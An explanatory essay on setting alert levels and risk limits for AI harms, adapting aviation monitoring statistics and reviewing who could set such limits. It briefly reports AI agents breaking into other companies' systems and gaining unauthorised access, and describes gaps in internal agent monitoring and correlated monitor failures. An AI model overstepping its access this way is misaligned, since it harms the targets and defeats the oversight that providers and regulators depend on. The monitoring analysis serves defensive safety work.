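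Menssen and colleagues compared eight methods on simulated data. The traditional limits, including the average plus or minus 2 SD, failed to keep false alarms at the intended rate. One reason is that these limits are symmetrical, whereas overdispersed counts have a long tail of high values. The best method started from prediction formulas of this kind, then adjusted the upper and lower limits separately by repeated simulation. Their examples come from toxicology and medicine, but a count of relapses per patient has much the same structure as a count of bad responses per customer. Providers can use the team's free software package.

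### Adding up small increases

A monthly limit ignores everything that happened in earlier months, apart from the rules on consecutive ones. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed an allowance:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's count − allowance)

The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. The allowance lies between the baseline rate *r*₀ and the higher rate *r*₁ that the organisation wants to detect:

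Allowance per unit of exposure = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ ln(*r*₁ ÷ *r*₀)

*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives this formula for monthly averages and notes that it makes the chart equivalent to a sequential test, with optimal power to detect the chosen increase. For ICAO's state and a 50% increase, the allowance is 0.20 incidents per 1,000 hours.

| Current year | Incidents | Allowance | Running total |
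|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 10.3 | 0 |
| February | 8 | 8.9 | 0 |
| March | 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| April | 11 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| May | 13 | 9.5 | 5.4 |

With a threshold of 10, a standard approximation gives one false alarm every 20 to 25 years, slightly fewer than ICAO's three rules produce. It also gives an average of about five months to detect a 50% increase, compared with six under ICAO's rules. Both are modest improvements. In this year the chart would probably be slower, because 11 incidents in June would breach ICAO's rule but leave the running total at about 7.

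Zwetsloot and colleagues report that CUSUM charts detect small and moderate changes sooner, while a simple limit is best for large changes and isolated bad months. They support using both. The CUSUM's main advantage for an AI provider is that someone has to choose the smallest increase worth detecting. SD lines are instead set by the variation in past data, so at high volumes they can trigger alerts for very small increases. A provider with 10,000 events a month and purely random variation would get an alert at an increase of just over 3%, which may be too small to matter.

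### Checking every day without extra false alarms

AI providers can check their data at any time, and repeated checks make an ordinary significance test unreliable. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, that chance applies to a single use, and a provider that repeats the test every day until it gives an alarm will eventually get one even if nothing has changed.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The provider chooses an increase to test for, such as *c* = 1.5 for a 50% rise, and calculates how many times more likely the results are with that rise than without it. If there have been *Y* incidents so far and the baseline predicts *E*:

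Evidence = *c*^*Y* × e^(−(*c* − 1) × *E*)

If the baseline is right and the incidents follow the Poisson distribution, the chance that this number ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. For January to May in ICAO's table, *Y* is 51 and *E* is 38.6, so the evidence is 3.9, which favours an increase but is well short of 20.

The sequential test is slow to detect a rate that worsens after a long normal period. In ICAO's example, each normal month roughly halves the evidence that the rate has worsened, so after a year of normal months, new evidence would first have to reverse all of those reductions. The CUSUM avoids this problem because its total never falls below zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A sequential test is therefore better suited to a period with a clear start, such as the weeks after a release, and a CUSUM to indefinite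 monitoring.

More advanced tests in this family drop the Poisson assumption. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes some that respond only to changes that worsen a system's performance, not to every change in how people use it. A provider would then avoid getting an alert just because the mix of questions changes when students return from their holidays. The paper notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to judging whether the evidence for governance decisions is sufficient.

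Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after release. They want such monitoring to have explicit rates of false alarms and missed changes, and to test separately whether the input data have changed and whether performance has worsened.

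### Engines and organisations

ICAO considers alert levels better suited to engines than to systems that involve people, because human activity is hard to measure reliably. It recommends a more flexible approach for those systems. This reservation applies even with better formulas. ICAO did not follow its advice closely in the 2018 manual's own illustration, which draws standard deviation lines over the number of fatal accidents each year from 1950 to 2014.

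Even for equipment, the choice of method can determine whether an alert occurs. Transport Canada calculates three alert levels from the same year of pilots' reports of hydraulic defects, which averaged 20 per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the average by 1.3 or adding two standard deviations gives a level of 26, and adding three standard deviations gives 28. Its advisory describes the differences as insignificant, but July and August breach the level of 26 and not 28.

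AI systems fall somewhere between an engine and an organisation. Data on a coding agent's harmful file deletions are fairly close to engine data, since software records every action and the counts are large. Data on bad responses to people in distress are less like engine data, because the measured rate depends on who is using the chatbot and on the judgement of clinicians, who often disagree. A provider can reasonably let a calculated limit automatically trigger a review of file deletions. For responses to people in distress, a person should look at the trend and a sample of conversations every month, whether or not the rate has crossed the limit.

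### Which baseline is valid when the model changes

Every method so far assumes that the past and present data come from the same process. Menssen and colleagues call this assumption strong but necessary. An AI provider that replaces its model every few months violates the assumption with each release, and may also violate it between releases by changing the model's instructions, tools or safeguards.

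Lack of data is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The coding agent in the earlier examples made 240 harmful deletions a month, or about eight a day. In 13 days, it would produce as many events as the state in ICAO's example recorded in a year. However, the first two weeks may be unrepresentative because early users tend to be enthusiasts who push a new model harder than most people will.

The greater danger is recalculating alert levels from scratch with every release. If a provider made four releases a year, each 15% worse than the one before, and based its alert levels on each new model's results, its rate would rise by 75% in a year without necessarily setting off an alert. The provider therefore needs two sets of alert levels. One is based on the current model's data and detects changes during that model's life, such as a new way to bypass its safeguards. The other is based on the last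 model whose record the provider judged acceptable, and does not reset with each release.

To find out whether a new model is worse than the old one, the provider should run both over the same weeks and assign tasks between them at random. Suppose the new model receives 5% of 2 million monthly tasks. At the old rate of 12 deletions per 100,000 tasks, it would be expected to make 12. Twenty deletions would still be below the 3 SD alert level of almost 23, but a model with the old rate would make 20 or more only about 2% of the time. During a gradual release, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence than usual, because keeping the new model at 5% for another two weeks does little harm compared with giving a worse model to everyone.

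If a random split is impossible, the provider has to allow for changes in what people ask the model to do. Suppose the old agent made 6 deletions per 100,000 short tasks and 36 per 100,000 long ones, and 20% of its tasks were long, so its overall rate was 12 per 100,000. If 40% of the new agent's tasks are long, its overall rate will be 18, even if its rate for each kind of task is the same as the old agent's. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a general way to correct for such changes. It models failures as a recurring process whose rate depends on the model version, the tools, the memory policy and other recorded factors, so that engineers can compare performance before and after a fix. This works only if the provider records every change in those factors, and it cannot separate the effects of two changes that always happened together.

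A completely new kind of product has no earlier model to compare with, so its provider can start from tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to decide when to stop testing. As testers run the system on randomly drawn inputs, the method updates an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. The provider can release the system once the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance, and the guarantee holds whenever testing stops. The bound doesn't cover the kinds of failure that testers have already found. For those, the provider has to estimate a rate from the tests and use it as a provisional baseline until real use has produced enough events to replace it.

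## Setting limits for events too rare to count

Providers hope that some harms will never happen often enough to establish a baseline. Suppose a company wants to limit the chance that its model helps someone carry out a chemical attack, and no such attack has happened. Its monthly counts are all zero, so their average and standard deviation are also zero. The usual formulas would then set the alert level at zero, and the company would get its first alert only after an attack.

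### What a clean record shows

A record without events still contains some information. Suppose an event has the same small probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The probability of seeing no events at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3 ÷ *n*, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 3 ÷ *n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The coding agent in the earlier examples carried out 2 million tasks a month. At that volume, the provider would need these clean records:

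| Limit to demonstrate | Event-free tasks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About an hour |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Six weeks |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 125 years |

A single event raises the upper bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the provider would then need 4.7 million tasks to support a limit of one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the provider detects every event. If its detector catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles.

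Replacing the model makes the problem worse. A model in service for three months completes 6 million tasks, so even a perfect record could not support a limit stricter than one in 2 million for that model.

### Life-critical software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

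Redundancy does not make such low failure rates feasible to verify. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Engineers could measure each program's failure rate in a feasible test, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that multiplying the rates depends on independence, and that confirming independence at this level would take as long as testing the whole system. An experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) also gave evidence against independence. Programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million test cases, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have.

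Nobody has found an error in this arithmetic, but engineers also use other kinds of evidence. Aviation regulators accept critical software largely on the basis of how developers specified, reviewed and tested it, without a measured failure rate. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input, including rare ones. Neither approach transfers easily to a language model, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line or has a formal specification of "does not help with a chemical attack".

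Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

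Larger fleets have since made the smaller of these distances achievable, as Waymo's 270 million driverless miles show. Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so one or two deaths would not show much about whether Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is stronger for injury crashes, which are far more common. The injury comparison supports a conclusion about deaths only if cars that have fewer injury crashes also have fewer fatal ones.

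Simulation can also shorten the test. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations and then corrected for how rarely these occur on real roads. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The result can be no more accurate than the estimate of how often real drivers create such situations.

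### Estimating collision risk without collisions

Aviation has used an indirect estimate of this kind for decades. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically under the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). This lets more aircraft use the most efficient heights but leaves less room for error. The target level of safety is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. ICAO's *Guidance Material for the Continued Safety Monitoring of the Asia-Pacific RVSM Airspace* (2026) counts one collision as two accidents, so the target allows one collision per 400 million flight hours.

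Aircraft flew about 2 million hours in the Pacific's RVSM airspace in 2025. At exactly the target rate, two aircraft would collide there about once every 200 years. Under the rule of three, it would take more than 600 years without a collision to show from collisions alone that the airspace met the target.

Even worldwide records contain few accidents of some types. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* proposes a method for setting safety targets and tries it on 129 fatal accidents involving large Western jets between 1990 and 2002. Only three of these were mid-air collisions, and none were collisions on taxiways. Where there are too few accidents to estimate the current risk, the method uses precursor incidents instead. It then sets the target so that the number of accidents does not rise as traffic grows, so the permitted rate must halve if traffic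 doubles.

*RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026), a presentation by Australia's agency, AAMA, explains that regional monitoring agencies estimate the RVSM risk in two parts. Technical risk comes from faulty altimeters and other equipment, and should not exceed 2.5 accidents per billion hours. Operational risk comes mainly from mistakes by pilots and controllers. The total risk should not exceed 5 accidents per billion hours.

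For technical risk, the agencies use a formula known as the Reich model, which treats each aircraft as a rectangular box. Two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap in length, width and height at the same moment. For aircraft flying in the same direction on parallel tracks, the expected number of collisions is:

*N* = *E* × (*λx* ÷ *dx*) × *Py* × *Pz* × (*vx* ÷ 2*λx* + *vy* ÷ 2*λy* + *vz* ÷ 2*λz*)

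Here *λx*, *λy* and *λz* are the box's length, width and height, and *vx*, *vy* and *vz* are the aircraft's relative speeds in those directions. *Py* and *Pz* are the probabilities that the two aircraft overlap sideways and vertically. *E* is the occupancy, the average number of other aircraft within a distance *dx*. If every aircraft has two neighbours within 120 nautical miles, the occupancy is 2. An agency can estimate each of these quantities from ordinary traffic and height measurements, even if no collision ever happens.

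The main input for operational risk is the large height deviation, in which an aircraft is 300 feet or more from the height that controllers assigned or agreed for it. A panel reviews each report and decides how many minutes the aircraft spent at the wrong level, or how many levels it crossed. For US Pacific airspace, according to ICAO, the panel includes experts from each air traffic control facility, officials from the national regulator and safety analysts. In outline, the agency then calculates:

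Operational risk = (minutes at wrong level × risk per minute + levels crossed × risk per level) ÷ flight hours

The risk per minute depends on how busy the airspace is and whether other traffic is flying in the same or opposite direction.

The panel's judgement matters because the number of deviations is a poor guide to the danger. In 2025 there were 86 reports of deviations at the handover point between the Incheon and Shanghai control centres. These deviations added nothing to the estimated operational risk, because the receiving controllers had spotted every error before the aircraft entered their airspace.

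### Airspaces that missed the target

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned operators that height deviations had pushed the risk in some oceanic airspace above the safety target. AIN's *FAA Worries About Oceanic Altitude Deviations* (2013) reported that the number of deviations had risen. Most of the pilots' errors involved conditional clearances, in which a controller allows a change of height only at or by a certain point. Pilots were confusing "at" and "by".

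The airspace over South Asia and the Indian Ocean, which includes the Bay of Bengal, later missed the target by much more. The Monitoring Agency for Asia Region (MAAR, 2021) estimated the risk at 36.8 accidents per billion hours in 2019 and 15.7 in 2020. The pandemic caused part of the fall by cutting flight hours by 66%.

Aircraft in this airspace spent 617 minutes at the wrong level in 2020, or about 10 hours out of 1.2 million. To meet the target at that year's traffic and average risk per minute, they would have had to spend less than about 180 minutes at the wrong level. Four of the 152 deviations, each longer than half an hour, accounted for 38% of the operational risk.

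Nearly all of the risk came from mistakes in handing aircraft from one control centre to the next. *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), a notice from Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, explains that these mistakes are dangerous because the receiving controllers may not know that the aircraft is in their airspace, or may be wrong about its position. The four longest deviations occurred on the western edge of Mumbai's airspace, where radio contact was poor and controllers could not see the aircraft on their screens.

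India responded by using satellites to track aircraft over the ocean and by testing automatic links between Mumbai's computers and those of neighbouring centres. Kolkata and Yangon began to share tracking data. By 2025, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), the region's estimated risk had fallen to 1.1 accidents per billion hours. Mumbai was still upgrading its system to support the automatic link five years after the tests. Around Manila, failures of such a link caused seven of the nine handover errors with technical causes in 2019.

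The Pacific has been harder to bring within the target. The Pacific Approvals Registry and Monitoring Organization (PARMO) put the risk above the target in its reports for 2019, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the Pacific and part of North-East Asia, deviations increased from 88 in 2019 to 114 in 2023, while the time at the wrong level fell from 520 minutes to 191. In 2024, the time at the wrong level was 880 minutes in the Pacific alone.

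These are the latest estimates in ICAO's report:

| Airspace, 2025 | Estimated accidents per billion flight hours | Target of 5 met? |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 8.05 | No |
| Routes between Hawaii and the North American mainland | 6.4 | No |
| Japan | 3.21 | Yes |
| South-East Asia | 1.82 | Yes |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 1.14 | Yes |
| China | 0.92 | Yes |

On the Hawaii routes, the risk fell by 57% from 15.1 in 2024, although deviations rose from 40 to 42. Controllers had a new tool that shows conflicts caused by wrong handover information, but they have to start it themselves. A new air traffic system for Honolulu is due in 2027. Elsewhere in the Pacific, one aircraft's deviation lasted 64 minutes and led to a software change and refresher training for controllers.

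Aircraft still fly 1,000 feet apart in the Pacific after years of missed targets. States have treated the target as a reason to find and fix the causes of risk rather than as a limit that closes the airspace. Averaging could easily have hidden the problem, because ICAO's figures for its Pacific and Asia areas, weighted by flight hours, combine to about 2.6, well within the target.

The agencies therefore also look for local "hot spots". MAAR's *Outcomes of RASMAG-MAWG and RMACG Meetings* (2024) describes the process as on trial since 2022. A boundary qualifies if it has enough deviations or contributes enough risk. South-East Asia met its target comfortably in 2025, but the boundary between Manila and Ujung Pandang in Indonesia qualified because of its risk, with only six deviations. Even after its figures improve, a hot spot can stay on the list until the states concerned have completed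 their safety measures.

All of these estimates depend on honest reporting. For 2025, MAAR received no deviation reports from Myanmar, and it suspects that some centres that repeatedly report no deviations are missing them. In the Middle East, MIDRMA's *MID RVSM Safety Monitoring Activities* (2026) puts the risk well below the target but notes that traffic data are incomplete. In airspace that Australia monitors, by contrast, reported deviations rose from 71 to 123 and the estimated risk more than doubled. The regional group welcomed the higher reporting rate as an improvement, though the risk itself could also have risen.

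### Estimating rare AI failures

An AI provider could start by defining its own equivalent of minutes at the wrong level. When an agent gains access to a system it should not be able to reach, the provider can record how long the access lasted before someone removed it. When a user gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons, the provider can record how many answers the user obtained and how detailed they were. A panel with technical and subject expertise could then grade each case, giving more weight to long access or detailed answers than to failures that a second safeguard stopped at once.

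Developers can also forecast rare behaviour from a smaller sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by estimating the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. For a specific harmful answer, a developer can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text. A few queries have much higher probabilities than the rest, and the highest rises with the number of queries in a fairly regular way:

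−log(highest probability) ≈ *A* × *n*^(−*b*)

The developer fits *A* and *b* to the riskiest queries in the test and then extrapolates to a larger *n*. With invented numbers, the forecast might look like this:

| Number of different queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer to any one query |
|---|---|
| 100, tested | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000, tested | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000, forecast | 1 in 460 |
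| 100,000, forecast | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million, forecast | 1 in 15 |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But a million queries would probably include one that produced a harmful answer once in every 15 attempts. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could predict behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

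Wu and Hilton (2024) tested other methods on very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used each method to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word or word fragment whose true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true values with about 4 billion random inputs, then limited each method to the computation needed to run about 65,000. Ordinary sampling within that limit would usually find no cases. The best method searched for inputs that produced the rare output and corrected for how seldom those inputs would arise. Feng and colleagues did something similar with simulated drivers.

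Both studies assume that real inputs resemble the test inputs. A provider can check this by forecasting the rate of a less harmful behaviour that is common enough to count later in real use. If that forecast is wrong by a factor of 100, there is little reason to trust a forecast for chemical weapons.

Where data are missing, providers can ask experts, as in the Delphi study on hacking described earlier. Experts are most useful for estimating individual steps that resemble things they have seen, such as how often a skilled attacker gets through a particular defence. Nobody has had much practice estimating the yearly chance of an unprecedented disaster and then learning whether the estimate was right.

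Bayesian methods combine expert opinion with the record so far. Suppose experts see a 90% chance that a failure rate is negligible and a 10% chance that it is one in a million tasks. After 3 million tasks without a failure, the higher rate is almost ruled out, with its probability down from 10% to about 0.6%. If the suspected rate were instead one in 100 million, the same record would barely change its probability, lowering it from 10% to 9.7%.

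Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who starts with no view of a program's failure rate, and then sees the program run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. For example, six weeks without a failure would justify only even odds of another six.

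Pooling data would also help. If five providers each ran 2 million tasks a month and shared their results, they could demonstrate a limit of one in a billion after 25 years instead of 125. This is still too long, and the result would be an average across five different systems. Pooling could help much sooner with precursors, though, because a bypass that one provider has seen twice may have happened 30 times across the industry.

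Aviation's experience suggests that sharing will need detailed rules. The Asia-Pacific agencies exchange full reports among themselves but remove aircraft call signs before sharing the reports more widely. When they considered giving more detail to international airline and pilot organisations, several states raised legal and privacy concerns. Incident-reporting laws may provide some of these rules for AI providers, but most precursors will probably fall below the laws' thresholds.

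### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Unlike bad weather in aviation, attackers search for a model's weakest point. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard when testers choose prompts at random. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it immediately and publish it, so the next attacker's chance of success may be close to 100%. A forecast based on ordinary queries can't account for this, so the provider has to include determined attackers in its tests and repeat the tests as attackers' methods change.

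Failures of AI systems are also correlated, because millions of users share one model. For example, two models could each handle 2 million tasks a month and average two failures a month. In the first, tasks fail independently at a rate of one in a million. The second has a hidden flaw with a one-in-1,000 chance of being triggered each month, and when triggered, it makes 2,000 tasks fail at once. The first model would almost never go two years without a failure, but the second would have a 98% chance of doing so.

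The second model's tasks in any one month succeed or fail together, so its 48 million clean tasks over 24 months count as only 24 independent trials. By the rule of three, the provider can conclude only that the monthly chance of a mass failure is probably below 12.5%. Applying the rule to all 48 million tasks would wrongly treat them as independent and give a failure rate below one in 16 million.

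Correlated failures also make redundancy less effective. If a model and a second model that monitors it each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same request one time in a million. If the monitor instead misses a tenth of the requests that the first model misses, the combined rate is one in 10,000. Two models from the same developer, with similar training data, are quite likely to miss the same kinds of requests. Providers should therefore measure how often the monitor fails on requests that the first model has missed, rather than multiply the two separate rates.

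The largest difference between aviation and AI is that aviation has an agreed model linking precursors to accidents. The chance that an aircraft at the wrong level hits another depends on size, speed and traffic, which the agencies can measure. They still cannot check the final figure against experience, because the 2025 estimate for the Pacific implies a collision only about once in 127 years. AI has no comparable model linking a successful bypass to an attack that kills people. That link depends on the attacker's skill, equipment and intentions, and experts could easily disagree about its probability by a factor of ten or more.

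An AI provider that announced a target of 5 catastrophes per billion tasks would claim a precision that nobody can support. It can set defensible limits on things it can observe, such as the share of expert attacks that get past its safeguards or how many minutes an agent has unauthorised access. It should explain why it chose those values and tighten them when models become more capable.

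## Who could set the numbers for AI providers

Whoever sets a target or alert level for an AI provider needs legal authority to make the provider use it, access to the provider's data, the technical competence to choose a sensible value, and enough independence not to choose a convenient one. No existing body has all four. Lawmakers have put many numbers into AI legislation, such as the minimum size of company a law covers and the deadline for reporting an incident, but none of the laws described here limits how often a model may cause harm.

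### Providers and their industry body

A provider can restrict or withdraw its own models without anyone's permission. It also has the most complete data and the staff who know the system best. But it isn't independent, because a strict limit may delay a product it wants to sell. Within a year, xAI removed the two numerical limits in its framework, which covered answering dangerous questions and lying under pressure.

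The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, could make providers' numbers more alike. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds as points, fixed in advance, at which a model needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. Three months later, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biology, although this is a capability threshold rather than an alert level.

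The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baselines as an open question and says that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires public discussion. That seems right. Engineers from competing companies are well placed to agree on a test procedure or a unit of measurement, but the people who would bear the risk should have a say in how much is acceptable.

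### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). A code of practice sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code voluntary but thinks it may shape expectations for AI developers worldwide.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe how a company that signs the code decides whether a risk is acceptable:

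1. It defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For some less common risks, it can use other criteria.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number, but a word such as "moderate" is also allowed.
3. It applies its criteria with a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable.
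4. It justifies the decision in a report on the model, which it gives to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Each company chooses the tiers, the size of the margin and what counts as "acceptable", so two signatories could accept very different risks and both comply. The AI Office has not set a number for them.

The code contains something similar to an alert level. Signatories must name "trigger points" at which they will run extra, lighter tests on a model. The examples include a period of time, an amount of training computation and a change in who can use the model. A rising rate of harm is not among the examples, although a company could add it as a trigger point.

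The AI Office has stronger legal powers than the code's wording suggests. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). After several AI agents broke into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

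The office has begun to use these powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act extends to the break-ins.

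Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size could closely read the frameworks of a handful of companies and ask why a limit is 5% and not 1%, but it could not calculate and maintain alert levels for every product those companies sell.

### US states and the federal government

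Three US states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the main duties:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
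| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A state can therefore punish a company for failing to publish a framework or report an incident, but the company still chooses the framework's thresholds.

Congress may also override the states. A bipartisan draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A state could then lose the power to enforce a target it had already worked out.

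The White House has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

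The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These standards are the most likely place for a shared American number to appear soon. They could, for example, require every company to have an alert level for agents that gain unauthorised access to other systems, and to tell its board about each breach. They could also contain no numbers, since standards for internal controls often specify who must check something and let the company set the limit. A company that left the accord would face no legal penalty.

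A Senate bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the government much more access. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, at least 21 days before release. Fines would start at $100,000 a day. The agency could then test the model thoroughly, but the weights contain no record of what happens once millions of people use it. The bill would also create incident databases and an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board.

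### Standards bodies and insurers

Standards bodies are good at agreeing on definitions and methods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

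The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would have the center catalogue the metrics that industry and researchers use, test whether those metrics work, and develop voluntary guidelines. This would be useful preparation for setting numbers. A body of this kind could specify how to count harmful file deletions and how to test the detector, but it would not have the authority to set a limit on the number of deletions.

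An insurer can influence a provider through its contracts, by charging more or refusing cover unless the provider keeps an indicator below some limit. It has a financial reason to check the provider's data and estimate risk accurately, which makes it more independent than the provider. But it can't influence a company that can afford to go without insurance, and it has few past losses to base its estimates on.

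An insurer also cares only about harm it would have to pay for. If a policy pays at most $500 million, a 1% yearly chance of $50 billion in damage costs the insurer no more than a 1% chance of $500 million, although the harm is 100 times greater. Insurers could therefore help set limits for frequent, moderate harms such as lost data, but the limits they set would be a poor guide for catastrophes.

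### Independent evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders who tested AI models saw little of what happened inside the companies. This began to change in October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

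OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what this access can achieve. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research, because faster progress leaves less time to make new models safe. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. Anthropic covered this acceleration in an August 2026 risk report. In a review published in November, METR found that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the research.

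In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI.

Five days after this assessment, Anthropic announced in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR's findings prompted the decision, but the findings show that a provider's own account of where it stands against a threshold can be too low, and that an outsider with good data can say so publicly.

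The public still cannot check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up their research. Readers have to trust METR, which is better than having to trust only Anthropic.

Evaluators can also find out whether a provider is counting everything. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor agents inside the company. When the test began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, so a rate based on its alerts would have left out any misbehaviour in those runs. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. An increase in alerts after this change could reflect wider coverage, so OpenAI would need a new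 baseline.

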